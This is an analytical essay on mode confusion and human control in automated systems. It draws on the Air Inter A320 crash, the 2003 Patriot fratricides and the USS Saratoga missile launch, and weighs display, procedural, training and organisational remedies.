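The aircraft started down from 5,000 feet and crashed about 45 seconds later at 2,620 feet. It should have been at about 4,300 feet at that point, according to RVS's *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg*. About 15 seconds before the crash, the captain remarked that they needed to watch it.

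The cockpit showed the active mode both near the number and on the main flight display. The European authorities had also required that the active mode be indicated to the crew. The pilots had just changed their approach plan and were concentrating on lining up with the runway. A designer can therefore meet a requirement to display the mode and still leave pilots likely to miss it, especially when they are busy.

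The French commission of investigation considered it quite probable that the crew had misunderstood the mode or entered the wrong number, and very improbable that the control unit had failed, but investigators did not prove that the crew had confused the modes. The FAA's *Facts Established by the Investigation* (2022), an English version of the commission's findings, states that the autopilot was almost certainly in vertical speed mode, but that investigators could not rule out a faulty button.

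In *A320 Strasbourg 1992 Accident Analysis*, Adenot and Nehme consider several possible mistakes. The captain may have forgotten to change modes before dialing in 3.3, or he may have meant to use vertical speed mode but dialed in the number from his briefing out of habit. The second mistake would be a slip rather than mode confusion, because he would have known which mode he was in. In either case, the similar displays made the mistake harder to notice.

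The crew also communicated poorly and left out required callouts. The captain had only 162 hours of experience on the A320, and the co-pilot had 61. The airline had not fitted the aircraft with a ground proximity warning system, which might have alerted the crew. But according to the Aviation Safety Network, the commission thought the design of the vertical mode controls could also have contributed.

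The FAA's *Recommendations Concerning the Crew* (2022) records that, a month after the crash, the commission approved a warning from the French aviation authority to airlines about confusing the two modes. A later change to the display added two zeros to the vertical speed, so the same setting now appears as "−3300". Pilots need no extra time to check the mode, because the clue is in the number they already have to read.

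### The order of 2 April as a table

Whether a Patriot battery fires without a further order depends on its engagement mode, the status of its launchers, and whether a track meets its criteria. Each condition has two possible values, so there are eight states. The table leaves out the override time and the last IFF check, and it treats the separate setting for ballistic missiles as the engagement mode.

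| Engagement mode | Launcher | Qualifying track | Without a further order | After "Bring your launchers to ready" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | Standby | No | No launch | Launcher ready, no launch |
| Semi-automatic | Standby | Yes | No launch | Launcher ready, waits for an order to fire |
| Semi-automatic | Ready | No | No launch | No change |
| Semi-automatic | Ready | Yes | No launch | No change |
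| Automatic | Standby | No | No launch | Launcher ready, fires when a track qualifies |
| Automatic | Standby | Yes | No launch | **Launch** |
| Automatic | Ready | No | No launch | No change |
| Automatic | Ready | Yes | **Launch** | No change, since the battery is already firing |

Only one state leads to a launch without a further order: automatic mode, a ready launcher and a qualifying track.

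On 2 April, the launchers were on standby and a track qualified for engagement, conditions that match two rows of the table. From the battalion's shelter, the director gave an order intended to prepare the launchers. It would have done so in semi-automatic mode, but the batteries were set to automatic, so the order fired them. Public accounts do not establish whether his console displayed the batteries' setting.

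Experience could easily have misled him. A launcher on standby can be in any of four states, and the order causes an immediate launch in only one of them. Someone could give the order many times in semi-automatic mode, or in automatic mode under an empty sky, without causing a launch. Commanders had also introduced the standby measure only after the Tornado's loss on 23 March, so nobody had more than ten days' experience with it.

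In automatic mode, a battery fires as soon as it has a ready launcher and a qualifying track. A shot can therefore start when an operator readies a launcher, when an operator switches from semi-automatic to automatic mode, or when a track qualifies, even if nobody has touched a control. A safeguard on the launcher command alone would leave the last two routes to an unintended launch.

### Did the false track and the training matter more?

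A skeptic could argue that mode confusion was a minor part of the 2 April shootdown. Patriot displayed a missile, because of either interference or a misread aircraft. Without that display, there would have been no qualifying track, and the order would not have caused a launch in either mode.

Mode confusion was not necessary in the same sense, because the crew thought a missile was coming toward them and might have fired deliberately. The crew that shot down the Tornado had time to think and was probably in semi-automatic mode, but still made a mistake. Alpha Battery's officers, however, took a second look at the other F/A-18 and held fire.

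If a crew with time for a second look would still have fired in half of such cases, preventing the mode confusion would have halved the danger, while preventing the false track would have removed it. The true proportion is unknown, and two crews' decisions are too few to estimate it. But the comparison supports one of the skeptic's points, that a better mode display might not have saved Lieutenant White.

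Mode confusion still mattered, because it took away the second look that the standby measure was meant to provide. A second look is useful because designers cannot eliminate every false track. *Machine Failing* attributes the false track on 2 April to Patriot radars that were close together and following the same aircraft, and describes this interaction as relatively hard to predict.

Mode confusion is hard to separate from inadequate training, because an operator who doesn't understand a mode has usually not learned enough about it. Sarter and Woods trace mode problems both to poor displays and to gaps in what users know. Their simulator experiment shows that experience can help with some errors. Five of the six pilots new to the cockpit entered a new target at least once without activating a mode that would act on it, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. Experience helped much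 less with the autothrottle mistake.

Patriot crews also needed training in when to doubt a track, a problem separate from mode confusion. That training could have helped prevent both shootdowns, while a better mode display could have helped only with the F/A-18. Training is therefore the broader remedy, but it does not replace a better display. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Defense Science Board found faults in Patriot's displays, software, protocols and operating philosophy.

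### "Arm and tune" on USS Saratoga

An order can have two meanings even when people operate every step, as a 1992 launch from a US aircraft carrier shows. On the night of 1 October, USS Saratoga was taking part in a NATO exercise in the Aegean Sea when its crew held a surprise drill with the Sea Sparrow, a short-range defensive missile. The crew fired two live missiles at the Turkish destroyer Muavenet, killing five Turkish sailors, including the captain.

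The Naval Safety Center's *Shipboard Missile Firing Mishap* (2021) describes how the order passed through the ship:

1. At 11:52 p.m., the operator of the target acquisition system, which finds targets for the missiles, assigned three ships to the crew of the rear missile mount. That crew did not know whose ships they were.
2. A minute later, he asked the ship's weapons coordinator for permission to "arm and tune" the missiles.
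3. The coordinator passed the request to the tactical action officer, who granted it.
4. The coordinator passed the permission back to the operator, who gave the order to the missile crew at 11:54 p.m.

According to an account quoted by Yaylali (2009), in *Lest We Forget*, the officers supervising the drill thought "arm and tune" was part of the exercise and did not realize that the missile crew understood it as preparation for an actual firing.

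The communications setup made the misunderstanding harder to correct. On their network, the console operators could speak only to the target acquisition operator, not directly to the officer who had granted permission. The missile system operator reportedly asked twice whether the launch order was part of the exercise, and the officers did not answer.

The Los Angeles Times' *Confusion Sparked Attack by Saratoga, Defense Sources Say*, published the following month, emphasizes a different mistake. Pentagon sources said that at least some of the sailors, whom the drill had woken around midnight, thought their ship was really under attack. The two accounts are compatible, since a sailor who believed this would have had even less reason to interpret "arm and tune" as part of a drill. But if that belief was the main cause, clearly announcing that this was an exercise would have helped more than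 wording the missile order more clearly.

The order in the Saratoga case had two meanings because the groups involved held different beliefs about whether the situation was a drill or a live engagement. This is not mode confusion in the strict sense, because no machine setting gave the order its second meaning. The closest similarity to 2 April is that an officer in each case approved what he took to be a preparation. The main difference is that the Saratoga order went to sailors, who could question it and apparently tried to, while Patriot's computer fired as soon as the launcher was ready.

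The Navy responded by ordering the removal of parts needed to fire many of the weapons, though commanders could keep the system working on ships that needed it for self-defense, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Navy Restricts Missile System* (1992) reports. Removing the parts reliably prevents a misunderstood order from launching a missile, but it also blocks correct orders. The suspension affected dozens of warships that relied on Sea Sparrow against low-flying missiles and fast attack boats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Halts Missile Use in Wake of Turkish Deaths*.

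### Showing the mode to whoever gives the orders

The most direct remedy for the error of 2 April would be to show each battery's engagement mode on the tactical director's console. Two rows of the table fitted what he knew, and he could have seen from the display which one applied.

Evidence from cockpits suggests that a small label would not be enough. Air Inter's pilots had the mode displayed in front of them. In the simulator experiment, the researchers switched off the signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway, and some pilots took several minutes to notice that the indications had disappeared, even though they were looking at the display. A display should therefore not rely on a missing symbol to show that a battery has changed mode. Color and shape matter too, since *Machine Failing* reports that buttons with too little visual contrast between settings have caused drone crashes.

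It would be better for the console to show what an order will do, with a message beside the launcher command such as "no launch" or "will fire at track 12". The computer has all three facts from the eight-state table and can combine them faster than a person. This would help both a director who did not know the mode and one who knew it but had forgotten its effect.

Reading such a line might take a second or two. A larger drawback is that the director would have to monitor up to six more settings on the battalion's console, one for each battery. The display would also depend on the data link. If the link failed, the console should show "mode unknown" rather than the last mode it received, because an outdated "semi-automatic" could be more dangerous than no indication.

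Designers can also indicate the mode through senses other than sight. In 1992, Sellen, Kurtenbach and Buxton published experiments in which people editing text had to switch between typing and giving commands. Visual signals reduced mode errors, but a foot pedal reduced them more, especially when people had to keep it pressed to stay in typing mode and so could feel which mode they were in.

An air defense version might require an operator to hold a switch down to keep the battery in automatic mode. This would make it hard for that operator to forget the mode, without adding any delay during an attack. But holding the switch would be tiring over a long shift, and a crew under fire might let go just when it needed automatic defense. The switch also wouldn't remind a director in another shelter which mode the battery was in. The text editing task was much simpler than an air battle, so the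 experiments are better evidence for the principle than for this use of it.

### A warning before an order causes fire

The console could also interrupt the director with the warning "This will launch at a ballistic missile. Continue?" Such a warning would have targeted the misunderstanding that occurred on 2 April.

Warnings lose their value if they appear too often. Sarter and Woods caution that a system that cannot infer what its user intends may have to question almost every action, and may interrupt at the wrong moment. Designers could use the eight-state table to limit warnings. For the launcher command, only the combination of automatic mode, a standby launcher and a qualifying track needs an immediate warning.

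The cost in time is easy to estimate. If *v* is the speed of the threat and *u* the average speed of the interceptor, each second of delay in launching brings the point of interception closer to the defended place by

*uv* / (*u* + *v*).

In the earlier example of a ballistic missile at 1.5 km per second and an interceptor at 1 km per second, each second of delay brings the interception 0.6 km closer. A warning that took five seconds to answer would use five of the 33 seconds available and bring the interception 3 km closer. Against an aircraft at 0.25 km per second, the same delay would bring it only 1 km closer, and there would be much more time to decide.

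The designers would also have to choose what happens if nobody answers the warning. If the system fires after five seconds, a distracted crew could still launch by mistake, but if it holds fire, they could let a real missile through. The warning therefore doesn't remove the problem of the default, though it makes the choice explicit.

A warning also would not reveal that the track was false. A director convinced that the missile was real might have pressed "continue", but the warning could ensure that someone had decided to fire.

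### Settings between automatic and semi-automatic

Hawley's criticism that Patriot's automatic mode is mostly all-or-none suggests another remedy, adding intermediate settings. One such setting could separate readying a launcher from releasing it to fire. When a launcher moved from standby to ready, the computer would place an engage hold on every track already in the queue, and someone would have to lift the hold before the battery could fire at those tracks. The battery would still engage new tracks automatically.

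With this design, the order to bring launchers to ready would never cause an immediate launch in any mode, so the director could give it safely without remembering the mode. This is stronger protection than a display because it works even if nobody looks at the screen. It would add one action, taking perhaps two or three seconds, at the start of an engagement. That delay could matter if many missiles were already in the queue, unless one command could lift all the holds.

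Designers could also let the system fire automatically only at tracks that two radars have detected. But this rule might not have prevented the launch on 2 April, since more than one battery reported the missile. A rule that required the radars to have independent errors would be safer but much harder to write and check.

Adding settings also gives the crew more to confuse. A third engagement mode would increase the number of states in the table from eight to twelve, and the crew would have to learn what "ready" did in each. Sarter and Woods recommend that designers reduce the number and complexity of modes where they can. The engage hold fits this advice better than a new mode because it makes the effect of one command more uniform. There is no public test of either change with Patriot crews, so the time estimates here are only illustrations.

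### Words that cannot mean two things

Commanders can change the wording of orders without waiting for new software. A unit could reserve one phrase for preparation and another for firing, and begin every exercise order with a word that is never used in live orders. On Saratoga, such wording might have shown the officers that they were approving a step toward a real launch.

Clearer wording in an order helps much less when a machine responds to what the crew does. If the tactical director had said "prepare your launchers, do not fire", the missiles would still have launched when the battery's crew moved the launchers to ready, unless the crew had noticed that the order conflicted with their mode.

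A read-back could reveal this conflict. Before readying a launcher, the battery's crew would reply with the battery's mode and whether it held a qualifying track, for example "automatic, one track, ready will fire". The crew can see the mode, so the director would learn it even if his own console did not show it. The reply would take perhaps four or five seconds by voice, longer than a glance at a display, and a commander could reasonably drop it when missiles arrived in large numbers.

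It works only if people listen. On Saratoga, a question about whether the order was real apparently reached the officers twice without effect. Requiring the crew to wait for an answer would be safer in an exercise, but dangerous if the radio failed during an attack.

### Checking the operator's model against the machine's

Designers can look for mode confusion before anyone uses a system. Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann published a method for this in 2002. It uses one description of the machine's states and the changes between them, and another of what the user can see and has learned to expect. A program runs the two together and searches for points where they diverge.

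Applied to the order of 2 April, the method would work as follows:

1. The machine's description contains the eight states in the table.
2. The director's description contains only the launcher's status and the track, because he does not know the mode. It has four states.
3. The program starts from every pair of states that fit together. "Standby, with a track" in the director's description fits two machine states, one in each engagement mode.
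4. It applies the same command to both descriptions. The director expects a ready launcher that waits.
5. In semi-automatic mode, the machine does what he expects. In automatic mode, it fires, and the program reports an error.

The program finds the mistake in a single step, without information about how likely it is. It also shows that adding the mode to the director's description would remove the mistake by making his expectation match the machine's behavior, provided that he has learned what "ready" does in each mode. Changing the machine so that "ready" never fires would also remove the mistake, and he then wouldn't need to know the mode.

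Degani and Heymann also look for cases where the user cannot do something that the machine allows, or sees an option that the machine will not accept. In air defense, for example, a crew that believes it can still stop a missile in flight, when the command no longer has any effect, might wait too long to act.

John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, used a similar check on the autopilot of the MD-88 airliner, also in 2002. He compared a model of the autopilot with a plausible model of what pilots expected, and an automatic search found a sequence in which the aircraft would climb past its assigned altitude. Pilots had already encountered this surprise in a simulator, so the result shows that the method can find a real problem, but it is weaker evidence that designers could use it to find problems nobody had noticed.

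Designers do the check beforehand, so it takes no time during a battle, but it can take considerable work. If a battery has eight launchers that can each be on standby or ready, two engagement modes, and a track that does or does not qualify, it has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. Six such batteries together have 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸, too many for a program to examine one by one. Analysts have to simplify, for example by recording only whether a battery has at least one ready launcher. Each battery then has 8 states and all six have 8⁶ = 262,144, which a computer can search easily. But each simplification might remove a detail that matters, such as the override time.

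The description of the operator is less certain than that of the machine, because designers can read the software but have to infer what people believe from manuals, training and interviews. Three of the 20 pilots in the simulator experiment knew how the autothrottle worked during takeoff but did not apply that knowledge. A check that assumed pilots would use everything they had learned would have missed their mistake. Barshi, who cites work on automation surprises from 1989 to 2024, writes that aviation still struggles with the supervisor's role.

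Units can also change a system's behavior without changing its software, as commanders in Iraq did by keeping launchers on standby in automatic mode. A check of Patriot's original procedures might not have included that combination. To catch the danger, someone would have had to repeat the check, or at least work through the eight states on paper, before the new procedure reached the batteries.

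## What changed after 2003, and did operators gain more control?

The right remedy for the 2003 shootdowns depends on their cause. If the operators were inattentive, the Army needed to keep them alert. If their units had prepared them badly, the Army needed better training and more experienced crews. If some accidents are unavoidable in a system this complex and fast, the Army needed to limit automatic fire or accept occasional losses. If the Pentagon had bought software without listening to the soldiers who would use it, the Army needed to change how it developed Patriot.

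### Were the operators at fault?

In 2004, Major General Vane asked the Army Research Laboratory how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic," as Hawley recalls. Vane worried about a "lack of vigilance" among Patriot operators and their "absolute trust in automation." His request led to the Patriot Vigilance Project, the assessment Hawley and his colleagues carried out that summer and fall.

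In both shootdowns the crews noticed the track and acted on it quickly, whereas a failure of vigilance usually means missing a signal. Their mistake was to accept the track's classification, and a more alert crew with the same training and displays could easily have done the same.

The British and American investigators agreed that the crew that shot down the Tornado had followed the rules of engagement. The case for operator error is stronger in the loss of the F/A-18, because the tactical director gave an order without foreseeing its effect. But reprimanding him would not have made the same order safer for the next director to give.

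Hawley and his colleagues traced the shootdowns to "undisciplined automation", which means automating tasks without considering the consequences for the people who remain. Patriot's designers expected operators to handle whatever the computer could not, but had paid little attention to what those tasks were, whether people could perform them, or how to train for them.

### Could a better organization have prevented the shootdowns?

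High reliability theory holds that some organizations can run dangerous technology with very few accidents. Organizational researchers Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe include air traffic control centers, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks among them. Such organizations study small failures, rely on experienced people and expect to be surprised. According to Hawley, Patriot units did not meet this standard either in 2003 or in 2017.

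Much of the evidence from Iraq fits this explanation. The Army knew about false tracks in Jordan but did not warn the units in Kuwait. Its board of inquiry criticized the crews' training as rote drills. Alpha Battery's officers, who examined the flight data before firing, avoided a second shootdown on 2 April.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding disagrees, arguing in *Machine Failing* that even experienced operators could not have reduced the risk much because they had too little time and information to override the computer. That reasonably describes the crew that shot down the Tornado, who had about a minute and could not see the wider air picture. It is less convincing for 2 April, when Alpha's officers did find the information they needed. A well-run organization also might not have left the battery that shot down the Tornado without its communications equipment.

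Turning a Patriot battalion into a high-reliability organization would be hard. Flight deck crews handle aircraft constantly, so they get plenty of practice and soon learn about their mistakes, but Patriot crews rarely see a real missile. Hawley also notes that several high-reliability organizations had to develop subcultures that put them at odds with their parent organizations. For Patriot units, that could mean keeping experienced operators in their posts when the Army's personnel system wanted to move them.

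### Was an accident unavoidable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow's normal accident theory is more pessimistic. Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex, meaning that their parts can affect each other in ways nobody expects, and tightly coupled, meaning that one event leads to the next so quickly that people have little chance to step in. He called these accidents "normal" because the system's design makes them inevitable, not because they are frequent.

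Paul Scharre, a military analyst and former Pentagon official, applies the theory to Patriot. In a passage that Ding quotes, he writes that the shootdowns "illustrate how normal accidents also can occur in military systems."

The theory fits the F/A-18 shootdown fairly well. A wrong track, reports from more than one battery, launchers on standby and an automatic engagement mode combined in a way that commanders apparently had not foreseen. The missiles launched before anyone could open the flight data display.

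It fits the Tornado shootdown much less well, because the interaction that caused the accident was hardly unexpected. Scharre himself notes that operational tests had revealed the risk of Patriot mistaking an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile. The Army had neither corrected the problem nor included it in operator training.

Part of the tight coupling on 2 April came from Patriot's automatic mode, which commanders could have changed without redesigning the system. Some mistaken shots may be unavoidable over many years of operation, but a particular one may still be preventable.

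### Did the Pentagon listen to users too late?

Ding's own explanation is that the Pentagon's procurement process leaves operators with confusing controls, hidden faults and known problems that nobody fixes. The Pentagon usually develops software in a fixed sequence called the waterfall model. Officials write the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the software, and soldiers test it near the end, when changing the basic design is expensive and slow.

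His clearest Patriot example is from the 1991 Gulf War, when a battery failed to intercept a Scud that hit a US barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, killing 28 soldiers. The software had a timing error that grew the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. Closer contact with the crews could have corrected that assumption.

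The 2003 evidence is more mixed. IFF had performed poorly in training exercises for years without a lasting fix, as Ding's theory would predict. He also argues that earlier feedback from users might have led to classification criteria that crews could adapt to local threats, which could have protected the Tornado. But procurement doesn't explain why commanders kept the batteries in automatic mode while putting the launchers on standby. It also doesn't fully explain why the test results were neglected, because the Army could have taught crews about known classification errors without changing any software.

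Ding's example of a better approach comes from a flight-planning program. During the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, an Air Force software team used comments from the program's users to make several repairs within 12 hours. This shows how quickly a team can fix software when it works closely with users, but it is weak evidence about weapons, which need much more testing before anyone can safely change them.

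These explanations overlap. Hawley draws on high reliability theory, normal accident theory and the criticism of procurement. Poor preparation is the best-supported cause of both shootdowns, because the Army's board and Hawley's team both identified it. Procurement helps explain why known faults lasted so long, and normal accident theory is most useful for explaining the combination of conditions on 2 April.

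### What did the Defense Science Board recommend?

From August 2003 to June 2004, a task force of the Defense Science Board (2005) studied how Patriot had performed in Iraq. Its full report is secret, but the Pentagon published a short summary. The task force called the defense against ballistic missiles a "substantial success". It counted eight of the nine engagements as successful and the ninth as probably successful, whereas the Army claimed nine successes.

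The task force identified three shortfalls:

- Mode 4 IFF "performed very poorly". The members were puzzled that this familiar problem had never received enough support for a lasting repair.
- Patriot, Aegis and airborne radar aircraft did not share and match their tracks reliably, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield.
- Patriot's operating philosophy, procedures, displays and software were a poor match for the conditions in Iraq. Operation was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

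The mismatch came from the traffic overhead. Iraq fired nine ballistic missiles at areas that Patriot was defending, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. Suppose Patriot recognized every real missile but wrongly classified a fraction *f* of the flights as missiles. The share of its missile classifications that were false would be

41,000*f* / (9 + 41,000*f*).

If the error rate *f* were 1 in 10,000, Patriot would produce about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its missile classifications would be wrong. With 900 real missiles and the same error rate, fewer than 1 in 200 would be wrong. The error rate is only illustrative, but it shows how software that a crew could reasonably trust during a heavy missile attack could be dangerous when the sky is full of friendly aircraft.

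Patriot's job in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. It could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, but it had no assigned role against aircraft. A crew that hesitated over a possible aircraft was therefore not neglecting a duty to stop enemy bombers.

The task force wanted "more operator involvement and control", which it said would require changes in software, displays and training. Hawley quotes unclassified passages from the secret report that call for a move toward a "man-in-the-loop" philosophy and for training in confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises".

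In an October 2004 briefing to Vane, Hawley's team similarly recommended that the Army reconsider automation and the operators' role, and develop more expert crews. The task force had finished its work four months earlier, so it did not simply adopt the team's conclusions. But both groups drew on the official investigations, so their agreement is not entirely independent confirmation.

A Raytheon spokesman told SpaceNews that the task force had confirmed that Patriot performed as designed. This could be true without contradicting the criticism, since the task force objected partly to using a design suited to heavy missile attacks in a very different war. In the same article, Coyle, the former head of operational testing, said operators could probably have more say in the decision to fire without delaying it too much.

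More operator control would also be harder to manage in future wars, which the task force expected to be more difficult than the one in Iraq, with missiles and aircraft attacking at the same time. Crews would have more tracks that needed human judgment and less time to examine each one. The public summary does not say which engagement mode crews should use in such an attack.

### More control for higher command

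The quickest change took control away from the crews. According to Hawley, after the F/A-18 shootdown the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defense, without specific approval from its controlling authority.

This was unusually strict because US weapons control rules normally allow a unit to defend itself. Hawley cites no written order for the restriction, and its start date is uncertain. Riggs's sources said Echo Battery still had authority to fire on 3 April, the day after the shootdown. The order may have come later, or may not have reached a battery that had lost contact with its battalion.

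Requiring approval from higher command can help when the controllers know something the battery does not. An Air Force controller might know that two friendly jets are returning, while the battery sees only one suspicious track. The requirement could have helped the Tornado. It would help less if the controllers saw the same false track as the battery, or if they relied on the battery's report that a missile was coming.

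Approval also takes time. In the earlier illustration of a ballistic missile attack, a crew has 33 seconds before it must launch. If a request to the Air Force took 20 seconds, 13 would remain for everything else. Hawley considers such approval often impractical against ballistic missiles and says the restriction effectively removed Patriot from combat. No more ballistic missiles arrived, so the war did not test the new arrangement.

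Withdrawing engagement authority does not change the engagement mode, so units could have reliably obeyed the order only by using semi-automatic mode or keeping their launchers unavailable until approval came. Hawley does not say which they did.

In 2017, Hawley wrote that limits similar to those in force during the 2003 invasion were still in place and that the Air Force retained engagement authority for any Patriot shot. The Army had also added oversight to the chain of command for engagement decisions, he reported. These changes meant that more people could stop a launch based on a mistaken classification, but the soldiers at the battery's consoles gained no new control.

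### Did the crew gain more control?

The Army's most ambitious proposal was a Fire Coordination Center at the battalion's command post. Hawley compares it to the combat information center of an Aegis cruiser. The center would have taken over the firing decision from the smaller crews in the battery and battalion shelters. Supporters argued that "two people inside a van" could no longer manage engagements by themselves.

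A larger team could notice more, because one member could follow the flight schedule while another examined a doubtful track and a third handled real missiles. But the team would also need time to talk. Hawley puts the time available for the decision in the Tornado shootdown at less than 10 seconds, while the British Board of Inquiry puts it at about a minute. The British figure is probably more reliable because the Board investigated the accident in detail. If Hawley's figure is right, a center of this kind could hardly have helped unless it had recognized the jet beforehand.

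In 2006, the Army included the center in the test of the Post-Deployment Build 6 (PDB-6) software release. Hawley listed the center among upcoming beneficial changes in 2007. In his 2017 account, he mentions added oversight but not the center, so it is unclear whether it ever became where Patriot units decide to fire. The center would have strengthened the battalion's control more than the battery's.

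After 2003, crews were encouraged to doubt the computer. According to Hawley, the most important change may have been the Army's acceptance that Patriot is not always right. Instructors began teaching operators how to query the system to check its classification and identification of a track.

Teaching operators to ask better questions makes the crew's existing veto more useful, but it does not give them more time to answer those questions unless the mode or the override time also changes.

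Better connections between systems could also help crews. In *Patriot / Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program* (2007), the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office reviews the services' weapons tests, reported a "marked improvement" since 2002 in how Patriot worked with other air and missile defense systems. The improvement was seen in a demonstration alongside the PDB-6 test, though some problems remained.

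The Defense Science Board had expected further improvement from the Medium Extended Air Defense System (MEADS), which the United States was developing with Germany and Italy. Its batteries would have had three radars with 360-degree coverage and better links to other systems. The Board expected Patriot to migrate fully to MEADS by about 2015. Instead, the Pentagon decided not to field MEADS and ended its part in the development in 2013, as DOT&E recorded that year. The Army later pursued shared networks through IBCS.

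Later Patriot software was meant to make the computer itself more accurate. The aims of PDB-8, which the Army began testing in 2015, included better identification of aircraft, fewer false tracks and improvements to Mode 5, a newer encrypted form of IFF. DOT&E reported that in early tests the IFF software sent too many queries and performed worse than the previous release in some respects. The Army then changed the software and planned to check the fixes in the operational test.

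Fewer false tracks would make every engagement mode safer but would not give the crew more control, because the mode would still determine whether a person had to order the shot.

Little public evidence shows that the engagement modes changed after 2003. In its summaries of the PDB-6, PDB-7 and PDB-8 tests, DOT&E did not report which mode the crews used or mention a new setting between automatic and semi-automatic. Hawley still described automatic mode as mostly all-or-none in 2017, and Kahn and colleagues still listed the same two modes in 2024. The Army may have changed its recommended default without announcing it, but Hawley does not mention a reversal of the 2002 instruction to use automatic mode against ballistic missiles, and he would probably have counted one among the important changes.

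### Were crews better prepared?

The Army added incidents like those of 2003 to its training, but most of the changes were additions to older courses. Hawley judged in 2017 that school and unit training had not become substantially longer, and that both were still shorter than research on expertise suggested for such a complex job. Operators still did not stay in air battle roles long enough to become truly proficient.

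He added that errors like those in 2003 still occurred during tests of new software, particularly when events did not follow the script. Hawley had spent years arguing for longer training, so his verdict needs some independent support, and DOT&E provides much of it. The table combines DOT&E's findings with Hawley's account of the PDB-6 test, in which his laboratory evaluated soldiers' performance.

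| Software | Main tests | Crews and training | Errors and procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDB-6 | 2006–2007 | More work for some operators, and a need for expertise beyond the Army's training standard | Fratricides, and conditions that could cause them, occurred far too often, according to Hawley |
| PDB-6.5 | 2008–2010 | Training inadequate for complex engagements | Some wrong classifications, and some shots at targets that Patriot should not have engaged |
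| PDB-7 | 2012–2013 | Training still inadequate, and many experienced operators had left the test unit | Procedures against some threats reduced performance |
| PDB-8 | 2015–2017 | Training still inadequate, with new problems in how people and equipment worked together | Classification and IFF faults in early tests, but hits on all five targets in the operational test |

The PDB-6 results were especially disappointing because the Army had designed that release to correct many of the problems found in Iraq. Hawley watched the test unit prepare from the fall of 2005 to the summer of 2006. The soldiers completed their scheduled training, but individuals and crews did not reach the required level of performance. As a result, when testers saw a mistake, they could not easily tell whether the software or poor preparation had caused it.

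Patriot also made errors in ground tests of PDB-6.5 in late 2008, more than five years after the Tornado shootdown. According to DOT&E's 2009 review, it sometimes misclassified targets, fired at targets it should have left alone, or failed to fire at targets it should have engaged. DOT&E gives no rate for these errors, so it's unclear whether they had become less common.

In May 2009, the Army also reviewed 102 critical tasks for Patriot soldiers. It confirmed 19 without changes, made minor changes to 19, rewrote 46 and could not test the other 18. Soldiers who had learned the earlier procedures would therefore have had a lot to relearn. The figures cover the whole Patriot unit, not just the operators who decide whether to fire.

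The PDB-7 test illustrates the personnel problem that Hawley describes. Before the test began in 2012, the Army transferred many of the test unit's experienced operators to units about to deploy. DOT&E found that the transfers left the test unit with many inexperienced users and very uneven skill levels. The Army had a good reason to send its best operators to deploying units, but frequent transfers make it harder for any crew to build up the experience that is essential in high reliability theory.

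The operational test of PDB-8 ended in November 2017, ten months after Hawley published his assessment. DOT&E again found that training did not prepare operators for complex engagements, a problem it also noted in the tests of PDB-6, PDB-6.5 and PDB-7. In its review for fiscal 2018, DOT&E judged PDB-8's effectiveness comparable to or better than PDB-7's, but reported that the training problems continued.

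DOT&E's public summaries do not define a "complex" engagement. The term might refer to a crowded sky, uncertain classification, several kinds of attack at once, or all of these. The findings therefore support Hawley's complaint about training better than they support any claim about mode confusion.

### Why did training change so slowly?

Hawley describes the way test findings were handled as one reason equipment problems received more attention than problems with people. If testers found a fault in the equipment, the program manager had to submit a plan to correct it, and an independent evaluator monitored the work. If they found that training was inadequate, the evaluator could inform the commands responsible for schools and units but could not require a plan from them.

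The Army Evaluation Center concluded from the PDB-6 test that the new software demanded more of operators than the Army's training standard prepared them for. But according to Hawley, the request to release the software mostly ignored those problems, and his team felt enormous pressure to support the release on the promise that they would be fixed later.

This complicates Ding's argument about procurement. The soldiers had a chance to expose the problem during the test, but nobody had both the duty and the authority to act on all of it. Involving users earlier would probably improve displays and software, but it would not by itself lengthen a training course or keep an experienced operator in the same job.

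The Army tried a different approach to unit training. Hawley describes a demonstration in which one Patriot battalion used a reconfigurable simulator, as part of a move from crew drills toward practice in active thinking, and he called it a tentative first step. In 2017, he wrote that new approaches to operator and crew training had been recommended but not adopted.

### What the tests left out

The Army also didn't fully recreate the conditions that had misled crews in 2003. For PDB-6, it had only one simulator that could feed artificial targets to a real Patriot battery, so it could test only one battery at a time. On 2 April, reports from several batteries had made the false missile more convincing. A test of a single battery could not show whether crews had learned to question such agreement. The Army later acquired a second simulator, partly to test two batteries together.

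In 2006, DOT&E also recommended that the simulators model IFF. Without this, they could not properly reproduce an aircraft whose transponder had failed, as the Tornado's probably had. The recommendation was still open a year later.

Some gaps in testing lasted much longer. In fiscal 2005, DOT&E recommended that the Army test Patriot during joint exercises with large numbers of different aircraft, the crowded conditions that the Defense Science Board considered important. DOT&E still listed this recommendation as unfinished in fiscal 2017. It also wanted flight tests in which the crew did not know when a target would appear. Such tests would address Vane's question about vigilance much better, because a crew that knows when to expect a missile doesn't have to stay alert through hours of boredom.

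The Army had similar trouble testing Patriot against an anti-radiation missile, the type of weapon a crew had mistaken the Tornado for. According to DOT&E's 2006 review, the Army had obtained a suitable target through the Navy, but it then went to a higher-priority project. The Army scheduled a test for December 2007, but DOT&E was still asking for one in 2013. In fiscal 2016, DOT&E reported that the Army had postponed the test until 2021 because no target was available.

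Such a test would mainly check whether Patriot could detect and destroy a real anti-radiation missile. It would not prove that the system could tell one from a descending jet. But better data on how the missile flies could help designers narrow the criteria that the British Board found too broad.

DOT&E's findings on PDB-8 show that poor preparation remained a problem some 14 years after the shootdowns. The findings do not show how well crews are prepared in 2026, because the Army has since had time to change its software and courses, and crews that use IBCS work with different control stations.

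## Does requiring a human to fire ensure human judgment?

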